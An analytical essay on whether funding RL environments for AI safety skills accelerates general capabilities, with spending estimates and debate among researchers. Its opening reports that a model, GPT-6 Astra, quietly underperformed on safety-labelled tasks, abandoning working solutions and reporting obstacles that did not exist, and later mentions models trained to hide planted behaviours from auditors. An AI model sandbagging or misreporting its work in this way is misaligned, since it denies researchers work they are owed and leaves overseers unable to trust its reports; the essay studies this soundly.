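Safety researchers need more than skill from a model. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra often did worse work on safety research without telling the user. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the findings at length, and *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, gives further details of the experiments.

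OpenAI presented each of a set of coding tasks as both safety research and capabilities research, changing only the names, comments and documentation. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Open refusals explain little of the difference. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed them, and 4.7 points after it also removed attempts in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Many of the tasks involve activities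 that look dangerous out of context, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor.

The experiment has two opposing implications for spillover. The unwelcome one is that OpenAI could turn safety research into capabilities research by changing the labels. If a model got better at the safety versions of these tasks by becoming more skilled, it would almost certainly get better at the capabilities versions too. BlueDot's warning about general capabilities presented as safety work applies here.

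The other, more hopeful implication is that raising Astra's safety score from 10% to 16% would make the model more useful to safety researchers without making it better at capabilities research. Astra was already capable of more than it did when tasks were labeled as safety work. OpenAI came close to demonstrating this when it subtracted the effect of one training dataset from the finished model's weights. Performance on the safety tasks rose and the gap disappeared, but OpenAI could not conclude that the dataset alone had caused the problem.

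A funder could therefore pay for an environment that rewards a model for either doing legitimate safety work properly or refusing openly. The grader would need careful design. OpenAI found that, in certain tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning scored covert underperformance higher than both full help and open refusal, and the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during that training. The builders would also have to make sure the model stayed reluctant to help with real attacks.

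The finding also makes it harder to measure what a safety environment teaches. If a model's score on alignment tasks rises after training, the model may have become more skilled or merely more willing to do them. Researchers could distinguish the two by also testing it on matched tasks without the safety label, as OpenAI did. A rise on both versions would suggest greater skill, and therefore spillover, while a rise on the safety version alone would suggest greater willingness.

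### Likely spillover, demand and evidence

No published study seems to have measured how much training in any of these three skills improves general agentic capability, so the spillover ratings below are judgements based on what each environment would make a model practise.

| Skill | Likely spillover | Demand from developers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Low with supplied articles, moderate with search. Calibration improved on unrelated benchmarks, but the effect on agentic work is unmeasured. | Moderate, helped by demand from finance | Fairly good for forecasting gains in small models, weak for spillover |
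| Auditing | Moderate, and higher if the auditor writes its own software. Unmeasured. | Growing, mainly among safety teams | Weak, because the main study tested auditors without training them |
| Alignment research | High for coding, experiments and general planning, lower for willingness to do safety work. Plans improved across fields, but the effect on capabilities research is unmeasured. | High for AI research in general, less certain for questions specific to alignment | Moderate for research plans, weak for experiments and judgement |

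## Whether donor money is too small to matter

Training on a safety environment could make a model more capable in general but still barely affect when advanced AI arrives, because developers spend far more than donors. On rough assumptions, a $10 million programme would bring general capability forward by between an hour and a few days. That is reassuring only if the same money does more for safety.

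### The argument from scale

In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that it is fairly hard for a safety start-up to do significant harm, let alone more harm than good, when the whole economy is already pushing so hard to advance AI. He was replying to a commenter who said that founders of safety organisations should avoid risk because their failures can do far more damage than an ordinary start-up's. Kidd is a founder in the field and declares this conflict of interest in the essay.

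Kidd allowed for some exceptions, such as a new AI developer the size of France's Mistral, but was unsure whether Mechanize and Calaveras also qualified. Those two are a problem for a funder relying on this argument, because both sell reinforcement learning environments. Calaveras has three employees, according to Built In's *Calaveras AI*, and has sold training data to four leading developers. But both companies set out to meet developers' demand for general skills.

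### What $10 million buys

At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain found, a $10 million programme could buy 5,000 to 50,000 tasks. A few very complex programming tasks cost $20,000 each, and at that price the programme could buy only 500. Simulated software can cost much more. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace chat program.

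A funder that wanted to publish the tasks might have to pay more. Suppliers charge four or five times as much for an exclusive sale because they can't sell the same tasks to other customers, and publishing the tasks would also end most later sales. With that premium added to the quoted prices, $10 million would buy only 1,000 to 12,500 tasks. A non-profit that built its own tasks could avoid the premium.

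Developers' budgets are far larger than this programme's. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, a hundred times the cost of this programme. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what it spent, but suppliers have grown quickly since. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). By June its annualised revenue was $2 billion. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January that the revenue of its rival Surge AI was close to $1 billion a year. Both companies also sell other kinds of data, so these figures overstate spending on environments, though they leave out the environments developers build themselves.

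Investors have also put in a lot of money. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Deeptune, which simulates the daily work of accountants and customer-service staff, had raised $43 million. Mercor bought Deeptune in July and raised $750 million in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

Computing costs more still. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, and $10 million is about 0.05% of that. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts the increase in the company's total computing bill, including the cost of serving customers,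 at $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the nine months to September. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of it from the last three months.

OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. That is a shortfall of about $10 million every two hours.

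### An estimate of about nine hours

To turn a share of spending into time, one has to assume how strongly progress responds to extra environments. For a small programme, a simple estimate is

T = 8,760 × e × g / S

Here T is how many hours sooner general capability arrives, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, g is the programme's cost, and S is the developer's yearly spending on environments. The term e is the percentage by which progress speeds up when the developer has 1% more environments.

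Nobody seems to have measured e, the elasticity of progress with respect to the number of environments. If it is 0.1, doubling the number of environments would make progress about 7% faster. With donor spending g at $10 million and the developer's own spending on environments S at $1 billion, the programme adds 1% to the developer's environments and speeds up progress by 0.1%. Over a year, this brings progress forward by 8,760 hours × 0.1 × 0.01, or about nine hours.

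The table varies both assumptions. The $3 billion column uses the rough combined annual revenue of Mercor and Surge AI as a high guess for a single developer's spending.

| Speed-up from 1% more environments | Developer spends $1 billion a year | Developer spends $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 53 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 0.1% | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.3% | 26 hours | 9 hours |
| 1% | 3.7 days | 29 hours |

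The bottom row is extreme, because it means that doubling the number of environments would double the pace of AI progress. The estimate also assumes that the developer uses every task and that an auditing task improves general capability as much as a commercial one does. Both probably make the result too high. But the speed-up might last longer than a year. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse simulated websites for later models and feed the records of old runs back into training.

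For a published environment, S should be one developer's budget rather than the whole market's, because every developer can use the same tasks at once. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* makes a similar point about commercial suppliers, which can sell a finished environment to another customer at almost no extra cost.

A free set of tasks is therefore worth relatively more to a developer with a small budget. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes found that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies on data of all kinds. That averages about $83 million per developer, so $10 million worth of free tasks would equal 12% of one developer's average spending. A public programme might noticeably help companies trying to catch up, even if it hardly affects the leaders.

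The programme also looks larger if one counts tasks instead of dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. Donors could pay for between a fifth of that number and twice that number. But DeepSeek's tasks probably cost far less than $200 each, because an automated pipeline extracted them from existing code.

### Whether environments are a bottleneck

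Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a "key bottleneck" for improving AI. If they are right, comparing donor money with total spending is misleading. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, describes data and compute as complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. Suppose a developer has enough computing power to train on 100,000 tasks but only 80,000 good ones. Another 1,000 good tasks would increase its useful training by 1.25%, while more chips would add nothing. In that situation e could be much higher than 0.1, and the programme might bring general capability forward by days.

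Low spending on environments is poor evidence that they matter little. According to interviewees, developers that spend billions on compute can still be short of environments because money isn't the main constraint. Good managers are scarce, they said, and one founder said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning, because they can't quickly increase spending on environments and still spend it well.

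But a shortage of skilled people also limits what a donor can add. If the programme hires people who would otherwise have built commercial environments, developers get more safety tasks and fewer ordinary ones. Forethought notes in its appendices that an AI application can slow general progress by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI, but can also speed it up by adding to the excitement that attracts investment. It expects the net effect to be very small for applications far from core AI research, such as negotiation tools. Environments are closer to that research, so a funder would add more to general progress by recruiting people who would not otherwise have built environments.

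### Environments and the trend in AI progress

Greenblatt has also argued against expecting better environments to suddenly accelerate progress. Greenblatt's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025) responds to the claim that companies had so far trained on poor environments and would make a leap once they got good ones. Greenblatt thinks better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. On this view, AI's fairly steady progress is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which seems enormous to the people working on it. Another advance mostly keeps progress on trend, because progress would slow if such advances stopped.

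Greenblatt accepts that companies may start putting much more effort into environments. But they would take that effort from other work that was probably almost as useful, so progress would speed up only a little. By the same reasoning, a developer that receives donated environments and moves its own staff to other work gains roughly what it would from any other gift of the same value.

Greenblatt gives a conversion that helps to check the nine-hour estimate. Multiplying effective compute by four is worth about half a year of progress, where effective compute means computing power adjusted for improvements in how developers use it. If equal percentage increases are worth equal amounts of time, an increase by a factor of m saves

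0.5 years × ln(m) / ln(4)

If $10 million of environments helps OpenAI as much as adding $10 million to its $19 billion of compute, m is 1.0005 and the programme saves about 1.7 hours. If adding 1% to a developer's environments helps as much as adding 1% to all its effective compute, the programme saves about 31 hours. The second assumption is generous, since environments contribute to only part of training. The nine-hour estimate falls between the two, so an e of 0.1 seems reasonable, if perhaps a little high.

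The trend argument addresses whether progress will rise well above the trend, so it does not rule out a smaller effect from a donor. A grant could bring AI forward by a day without anyone noticing. Because a grant comes from outside the developer's budget, it also adds to total resources, whereas a company that moves staff from one project to another gives something up. Greenblatt also argues that improved methods of making training data probably help future models less than other research advances do. If so, spillover of this kind would fade within a few years.

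### The compute that a task uses

The programme's price also leaves out what a developer spends on training with the tasks. Erdil and colleagues reach their figure of $2,400 per task by assuming that the model makes 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens. They price the tokens at $15 per million, which is what customers then paid for output from the Grok 4 model, on the grounds that the developer could have sold the same computing power at that price. One training run then costs

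64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses a task in five runs, that task takes $2,400 of compute in total. At this rate, 5,000 tasks would use $12 million of compute and 50,000 would use $120 million. A $10 million programme that funded 50,000 tasks could therefore steer compute worth twelve times its own cost.

This estimate was a forecast by people who sell expensive tasks. When they published it in August 2025, attempts at leading developers' tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in their experience. They reached 500,000 by extending a trend of fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI had observed. Greenblatt's estimate for a hard programming task is much lower, $10 to $1,000, which would put the programme's total between $50,000 and $50 million.

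jsd, a commenter under Greenblatt's essay, pointed out that most of the gap comes from the cost of a single attempt. Greenblatt put this at $0.10 to $1, while Mechanize's figures imply $7.50. Greenblatt replied that developers also train on many shorter tasks, and that the prices customers pay could easily be three times what the computing costs the developer. Reducing Mechanize's estimate by that factor gives $800 per task, or $4 million to $40 million for the programme. Greenblatt agreed that the gap narrows considerably for the hardest tasks.

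Even $120 million is about 0.6% of OpenAI's projected research compute for one year, and the developer would spend it over several training runs. Steering compute toward new tasks also doesn't necessarily increase spillover. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's filing describes the company as consistently short of computing power. New tasks would therefore probably displace others, possibly programming tasks that teach more general skills.

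However, a sensible developer would drop its worst tasks first. Some of these may have unreliable graders, or be so easy that the model learns almost nothing from them. A well-made auditing environment could easily improve both general capability and auditing more than these tasks do. The steering objection is therefore strongest when a developer has plenty of compute and few good tasks, as Mechanize expects. When good tasks are plentiful, steering compute towards auditing is mostly a benefit to the funder.

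### Rare tasks and copied methods

A collection of 5,000 tasks might be 1% of a developer's total and still include nearly all of its auditing tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that developers want breadth and variety as well as more tasks in each field. Training on a new kind of task can also teach a model more than further training on a familiar kind. Suppose that every doubling of the tasks in a field improves a model's skill there by the same amount. Adding 5,000 tasks to 500,000 programming tasks would then be about a seventieth of a doubling, while adding them to 1,000 auditing tasks would be more than two and a half doublings.

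Most of this improvement would be in auditing, which is what the funder wants. Spillover occurs only if the tasks teach habits that help with other work and that the rest of the training doesn't already teach. Tasks on a rare subject don't necessarily do this. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, so tasks can differ a great deal in what they add.

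Methods are a bigger problem for the argument from scale, because they can spread without much money. The SWE-smith tasks cost less than $1,400 to make, yet they helped Alibaba build about 800,000 of its own. Alibaba's tasks were worth far less than the $160 million that many would cost at even $200 each, and the company could have found other starting points. Still, comparing budgets would not have predicted how widely the method spread.

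The same could happen with a safety environment. If a grant showed that training on planted faults produces a much better auditor, developers might spend $100 million of their own on similar environments. Their spending would multiply the original environment's effects on both safety and general capability. Forethought recommends this kind of demonstration as a way for donors to redirect market forces. The nine-hour estimate covers only the tasks that the programme pays for, so a funder with a new method should not use it.

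### If the money is too small to do harm, can it do any good?

One objection to Kidd's argument is that it seems to apply equally to the benefits. A programme too small to speed up AI may also be too small to make it safer, in which case the funder should spend the money on something else.

The usual reply is that donors concentrate on neglected work. Forethought advises them to choose applications that the market gives companies little reason to develop, and a small sum can make a large difference there. The next table shows how much depends on this. It uses an e of 0.1 again, and a version of the formula that also works for large additions:

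T = 365 days × ((1 + g/S)^e − 1)

Here S is what everyone already spends each year on environments for the skill in question. All three amounts are invented.

| Existing spending on the skill | Increase from a $10 million programme | Skill arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 15 days |
| $200 million | 5% | 1.8 days |
| $1 billion | 1% | 9 hours |

If developers and donors already spend $20 million a year on auditing environments, the programme brings auditing skill forward by about 15 days and general capability by nine hours. If they already spend $200 million, it brings auditing skill forward by less than two days and general capability still by nine hours. Nobody seems to have published the real figure, so it would be worth asking developers for it before making a grant.

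The reply is weaker for skills that depend heavily on general ability. AuditBench's agent, for example, mainly lacked persistence and care with evidence. Developers spend enormous sums on improving both because they help with almost everything developers sell. Donors can therefore add little to an auditor's general abilities, but they can add much more to specialised ones, such as knowing how models hide things, where they may be nearly the only funders.

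Concentration also affects the worry that small harms add up. Suppose twenty groups of funders each spend $10 million on auditing environments in the same year. Under the same assumptions, general capability arrives about a week sooner. Each programme does nearly the same harm however many others there are, so no group can excuse its share as small. The benefit of each programme, however, shrinks as more are added. The first brings auditing forward by 15 days, but all twenty together bring it forward by only about 99 days, or five days each on average. The twentieth brings auditing forward by about two days and still brings general capability forward by more than seven hours.

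A funder should therefore consider what others are likely to fund before deciding that its own programme has a good ratio of benefit to harm. Splitting the money among forecasting, auditing and different kinds of alignment research would slow the fall in benefits but do little to change the harm.

### Swamping and replacement

Companies can also respond to a donation in ways that reduce its effect. They might invest so much in the same skill that the donor's contribution makes little difference (swamping), or they might spend less on it because the donor has already paid (replacement).

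Swamping makes a grant less useful over time but does little harm. Companies show signs of becoming interested in skills related to safety. A company called Idler, for example, advertises ready-made datasets for "enterprise safety", programming and self-improving AI on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Forethought points out that the market may take a year or two to catch up, and that a short lead can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial time or speeds up later work. A donor could get such a lead by funding environments that companies will want soon but have not yet begun to buy.

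Replacement is worse, because it can turn a safety grant into a subsidy for general AI development. Suppose a developer plans to spend $4 million on auditing environments and then receives a free set that cost a donor $10 million. If the developer cancels its own purchase and the two sets are of similar quality, the grant adds only $6 million worth of auditing environments. The developer then spends the $4 million it saved on whatever it wants next, which may well be more programming tasks. If it had planned to spend $10 million on auditing environments, the grant would have added nothing for safety and freed $10 million for other uses.

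The harm would still be small relative to the developer's budget. But choosing the skill or designing the environment carefully can't prevent it, because the spillover comes from money the developer saves, not from what the model learns. A funder could reduce the risk by asking the developer to match the grant or maintain its existing spending on the skill, although the funder would have trouble checking what the developer would have spent without the grant.

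Automation creates a similar problem, since it may soon make the same environments cheap for anyone to build. In the 2025 essay, Greenblatt expected AI to give people more and more help with building environments, but not to build good ones mostly on its own within a year or so. ChinaTalk observes that an environment loses value as models improve, and that a developer may eventually do just as well by asking GPT-6 Astra to make a similar one. Forethought advises favouring work that will be slow to automate, such as work that needs human input, and funding good datasets rather than software designed around a particular model. For an auditing programme, this supports paying experienced auditors to record how they investigated real faults. A developer could not easily generate those records itself, and they would still be useful with a different model.

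## When the safety gain outweighs a faster general advance

A grant that brings dangerous AI closer by a few hours can still be worth making if it brings a useful safety skill forward by much longer. How much longer it needs to be depends on how harmful it is for AI in general to arrive sooner, and people who worry about AI disagree widely about that. By rough estimates, this disagreement should change a funder's decision about some environments, but not about those for the most neglected skills.

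### What a delay is worth

Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of getting an application earlier against the better preparation that a delay in AI as a whole would bring. It doesn't try to measure either benefit, and says people disagree too much about the harm of faster AI progress for one answer to satisfy everyone. But it expects some applications to be worth having early, however harmful someone thinks faster progress is.

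Funders can mostly skip weighing the safety gain against a faster general advance for what Forethought calls peripheral applications, such as negotiation tools, because these hardly affect when advanced AI arrives. A forecasting environment that supplies its own news articles is fairly close to peripheral, an auditing environment is less so, and an environment that teaches a model to run machine-learning experiments is not peripheral.

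The tradeoff also depends on timing. Forethought expects the loss from going without helpful applications to grow as AI drives more of what is important in the world. A good auditor would help a developer a lot in deciding whether to let a model run its research, but less a few years earlier, when people could still check most of the work themselves. But an extra month of delay may also be most valuable at that late stage, because researchers could then study nearly dangerous models, so it isn't clear whether the value of the auditor or the value of the delay rises faster.

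Turning down a grant is a weak way to delay AI. Forethought points out that when some investors drop an innovation, others may step in. It prefers speeding up good applications partly because nearly everyone welcomes them, whereas trying to slow technology down creates opponents. One funder can speed something up without anybody's agreement, which makes it easier to act on a good decision but also gives people no say in a bad one they would have objected to.

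### A break-even formula

Suppose a grant makes a safety skill arrive s days sooner and general capability d days sooner. Let v be the value of having the skill a day earlier, and c the cost of having general capability a day earlier. The grant does more good than harm if

s × v > d × c

which is the same as s/d > c/v. The ratio c/v is how many days of earlier safety skill it takes to make up for one day of earlier general capability.

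To compare v and c, we can express both as changes in the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a good auditor arriving a year earlier would lower this chance by 1 percentage point. An alarmed reader thinks general capability arriving a year earlier would raise it by 10 points, and a calmer reader thinks 1.5. To offset each day of earlier general capability, the auditor would have to arrive ten days earlier by the alarmed reader's estimate and one and a half days earlier by the calmer reader's.

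Even the calmer reader's ratio is above 1, because c includes v. If danger arrives a day sooner and the auditor doesn't, researchers lose a day of working with the auditor. People also lose whatever else they would have done with that day, such as passing laws. Someone could reasonably choose a ratio below 1 only by counting the benefits of earlier AI, such as new medicines, against the risk.

The table applies these invented values to a $10 million programme of auditing environments, which would bring general capability forward by about nine hours under the earlier assumptions. The last two columns show the net change in the chance of catastrophe, in parts per million.

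| Others' yearly spending on auditing environments | s/d | Alarmed reader | Calmer reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 41 | 314 lower | 399 lower |
| $200 million | 4.9 | 51 higher | 34 lower |
| $1 billion | 1 | 90 higher | 5 higher |

Both readers would fund the programme if others spend $20 million a year on the skill, and neither would if others spend $1 billion. The alarmed reader would fund it only if existing spending is below about $96 million, and the calmer reader only if it is below about $660 million.

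The least certain number in the nine-hour estimate is how strongly progress responds to extra environments, but it hardly affects these ratios. If the response is three times as strong, the speedups in auditing and general capability both roughly triple. The ratios depend much more on how little others spend on the skill compared with environments in general, and also on how much an auditing task adds to general capability. The estimate assumed it adds as much as a commercial task. If it adds only half as much, every ratio in the table doubles, and the $200 million case almost breaks even for the alarmed reader.

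The auditing programme also has to do better than break even, because the funder could spend the $10 million on something else. Suppose an alternative grant of the same size had no spillover and lowered the chance of catastrophe by 350 parts per million. In the case most favourable to the auditing programme, the alarmed reader should still prefer the alternative, while the calmer reader should prefer the auditing programme.

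### Time that extra researchers cannot replace

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI risk organisations, criticised this kind of reasoning in a 2022 note on differential technological development. He kept hearing researchers say that their work advanced capabilities but was good on net because it advanced alignment more, and he thought that most such work did more harm than good.

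His reason is that many people can share some of the work alignment needs, but the rest has to happen in sequence. Enough researchers could study how an AI model behaves by each taking a different part. But people can't build on a concept until somebody has found it, and Soares doubts that a crowd would have reached general relativity much faster than one person thinking hard for years. A field may even need a new generation, trained in a flawed framework but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, however many people join.

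In his simplified example, alignment takes 25 years of sequential work plus 900 years' worth of work that people can share, and artificial general intelligence is 26 years away. A project completes all the shareable work but brings artificial general intelligence two years closer. That leaves only 24 years for the sequential work, so alignment can't be finished in time.

Soares's rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide up the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, and auditing is very close to that. On his view, an auditing environment would use scarce time to get more of a kind of labour that will be plentiful later, so v in the formula is small.

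The objection still doesn't rule out every grant. Suppose the sequential work is equally likely to take any length of time from 0 to 50 years. Each lost year then adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If a year of earlier auditing is worth only 0.1 points, c is 2.1 points a year and the required ratio is 21. A programme in a field where others spend $20 million a year would pass, with its ratio of 41, but a programme in a field where others spend $200 million would fall far short. The researchers Soares was answering claimed a ratio of about two to one.

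Soares was also writing about human researchers, but a model with good conceptual judgement might do some of the sequential work faster. If an environment for alignment research cut the time needed from 25 years to 22, losing two of the 26 years available would still leave enough time. Unfortunately, conceptual judgement is both the skill that would do most to overcome his objection and the one most likely to speed up AI in general.

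He did not oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He was more positive about some unusual theoretical work, provided that researchers didn't publish advances likely to bring AI much closer. He had a different worry about mainstream work, which is more likely to speed up AI but usually by less, because somebody else would have had the same idea within months or years. Most environments are mainstream in this sense. A training method that worked surprisingly well would be an exception, and a funder might want to agree with the grantee beforehand on what to do with one.

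Soares also rejected the idea that researchers could advance quickly to the verge of dangerous AI, then pause to study a real dangerous system. He expected them to have little time for this, because several groups tend to make the same discovery, researchers publish important ideas and companies are bad at protecting secrets from theft. A funder who wants better auditors for the final months before dangerous AI should therefore consider how long that period will last.

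One reader objected that however quickly researchers solve alignment, other companies and countries still have to use the solution. Another answered that developers would have a reason to adopt it if aligned AI cost no more to build and worked better for customers. Both points bear on v, because an auditor is worth much less if only the most careful developers use it.

### How easily people get the sign wrong

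Another reply to Soares agreed with him but added that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a researcher can argue plausibly that the research is good or that it isn't, and will tend to conclude that it is. A funder choosing v can likewise argue plausibly for different values.

A founder of Coordinal, a start-up that tried to automate safety research, describes in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* getting opposite verdicts on the same idea from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month apart. The founder asked whether a company would still do net harm if it brought advanced AI slightly closer but worked directly on the core problems of aligning superintelligence.

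The answers did not settle the question. One commenter thought shortening AI timelines counted against a company only if nothing else made up for it. Another first said that every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then limited the claim to developers of general-purpose frontier AI and said narrow, useful products were probably fine.

Oliver Habryka thought almost all start-ups are good for the world. His exceptions were mostly companies that bet on creating very powerful AI or on speeding up AI-driven research. He also asked whether a company would make the eventual jump in AI's abilities more abrupt, or use up the political goodwill that coordination needs. The formula leaves out these harms unless a funder adds them to c. They count most against environments that teach models to do AI research, and much less against those that teach forecasting.

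Efforts to help AI safety can end up advancing capabilities instead. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, someone who had helped MIRI to recruit from 2018 to 2020 recalled the workshop participant whose plans changed most obviously. This person arrived with little interest in AI safety, decided to work on it, and a few months later left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Ryan Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS programme alumni were working on capabilities at leading developers. Funders could track environments similarly by asking a year later who used them and for what.

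A funder can also guard against its own optimism by asking people with no stake in the grant to estimate s and d, then halving s and doubling d. This would divide the ratio by four, so 41 would fall to about 10, which is just enough for the alarmed reader, and 4.9 would fall to about 1.2, which is too little even for the calmer one.

### Environments that developers buy

The most direct public argument about safety environments took place under Kidd's essay in November 2025. Habryka wrote that encouraging young people to found AI safety organisations will usually lead to "vaguely safety-adjacent" environments sold to big developers. He guessed, without confidence, that these environments make things largely worse, but he was fairly confident that they don't make things much better. He argued that safety organisations can't rely on the market to correct them, so they need founders who understand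 the problem well enough to notice when they are going wrong.

A commenter replied that building such environments does some net good, though less than most other technical safety work that someone with deep knowledge of the field could do. The commenter's main argument was that better-behaved models make real misalignment easier to spot. Insecure code and false reports of success that come from carelessness can hide the work of a model preparing an attack. When models are less careless, developers can also set their monitors to react to much weaker signs. The commenter was less sure that the training would reduce real misalignment, but suspected that some of it would.

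Habryka answered that results would vary enormously. He was interested in environments that train models to monitor other models, but would want to look into the details. He expected most environments to make models "more helpful" and serve as generic training data, like his imagined Wikipedia exercise. Builders would struggle to prove him wrong because, as Barber and Denain found, suppliers don't always know what customers do with their environments. A donor could at least require developers who get free access to report how they used the tasks.

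This disagreement is partly about spillover but more about v. The commenter's case depends on a better than even chance that present methods, carried out well, will produce AI that is more competent than people and aligned enough to take over safety research. Habryka doubts that applied safety work has achieved much. Elsewhere in the thread he judged Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be about as aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if scaled to superintelligence. If he is right, v is close to zero and no realistic ratio is high enough. Experiments on today's models can't settle the disagreement, because it is about much more capable ones.

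Even if Habryka's prediction about most environments is true, the average environment may not be harmful. If two out of ten environments each lowered the chance of catastrophe by 300 parts per million and the other eight each raised it by 50, together they would lower it by 200. A funder who could recognise the two good ones and fund only those would lower it by 600 and save most of the money. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who chooses the environments. The commenter thought it good for people with deep knowledge of AI safety to advise these projects, but not ideal for them to do most of the building, since they have better uses for their time.

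### Warnings that never come

The main drawback the commenter named is that safety environments remove embarrassing failures, which makes developers look more competent and less reckless than they are. Removing those failures may also prevent a minor incident that would have frightened governments into acting. These effects are separate from any capabilities spillover.

The commenter wasn't sure how much weight to give this, but expected the effect of donor-funded environments to be small. Companies care about their image and will build the environments that improve it most, which leaves donors with the ones that improve it less. Incidents that better training would have prevented are also poor warnings, because the company can apologise, promise to use the training next time and point to research showing that it works. It wouldn't have that excuse if the model had misbehaved after careful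 training.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that careless training leads to four incidents, each with a 5% chance of prompting serious regulation. The chance that at least one does so is 18.5%. If better training prevents two of the incidents, and each of the other two is twice as likely to prompt regulation, the chance is 19%, about the same with half as many warnings. But if the remaining incidents are no more likely to prompt regulation, the chance falls to about 10%.

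Researchers can replace some of the lost warnings by training an experimental model without the safety environments and publishing what goes wrong. The commenter knew people working on this. However, such demonstrations are easier to dismiss than an accident because critics can say the researchers set up an unrealistic situation.

A more serious problem arises if training hides a fault without fixing it. AuditBench deliberately trained its target models not to confess to their planted behaviours. A developer that rewards a model for appearing honest could hide faults by accident, and warnings would then be fewer and come later.

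This drawback applies mainly to environments that train a model to behave well. An environment that trains a model to audit other models should have the opposite effect, because a better auditor finds more faults. But the findings go to whoever runs the audit, which will often be the developer. A funder that wants governments and the public to hear about them could make publishing serious findings a condition of the grant.

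## How safety funders have weighed the risk

Safety funders have published little about capabilities spillover. Coefficient Giving named the risk in its call for AI forecasting projects and explained why it thought the benefits were probably larger. The published selection criteria for two bigger technical safety research programmes, one from the same funder and one led by the British government, don't mention spillover. Funders have tried some conditions that would limit spillover, such as a narrow scope and unpublished test questions, but no funder seems to have required a grantee to measure transfer.

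### The forecasting call

Coefficient Giving planned to give $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. The money was for AI that makes forecasts more accurate or more relevant to important decisions, and for AI that supports sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers and tests of whether a model contradicts itself.

The funder thought the net effect of these projects was more likely to be positive, despite the risk that they would produce training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores. Its reasons were that the sums were modest, the projects concerned downstream tasks rather than fundamental improvements to models, and the work would help models extract, organise and express knowledge more accurately. It also said it had limited the scope to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive abilities.

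The modest budget is a good reason to expect little spillover from training data. On the assumptions used earlier, $10 million spent entirely on environments would bring general capability forward by about nine hours, and only part of the budget was for anything a model could train on. The argument is weaker for benchmarks, because Coefficient Giving hoped they would influence companies with far more money. It wanted grantees to put results on public websites and add new models as they came out, which might start a "race to the top" among developers. A benchmark that did so would affect AI development much more than its budget suggests. The spillover would probably be small if developers competed to make their models flatter users less, but competing on forecasting accuracy might lead them to improve search and reasoning in general.

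The claim about downstream tasks is only partly true. Most of the suggested projects would have used existing models. One was a tool for breaking a vague question about a policy's overall effect into smaller questions about things people can measure. But part of the call came close to funding a forecasting environment. Coefficient Giving invited large sets of automatically generated questions, which it expected to improve the training of AI forecasters, and it wanted research to confirm that they did. It also invited datasets for teaching models to reason soundly.

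The nature of the work is the least convincing of the three reasons, because extracting and organising knowledge is useful in almost any office job. Calibration and transparency are better examples of abilities with little spillover. Coefficient Giving suggested testing transparency by asking a model to justify an answer, changing the factor it cited and checking whether the answer changes too. Training on that test would mainly teach a model to explain itself accurately.

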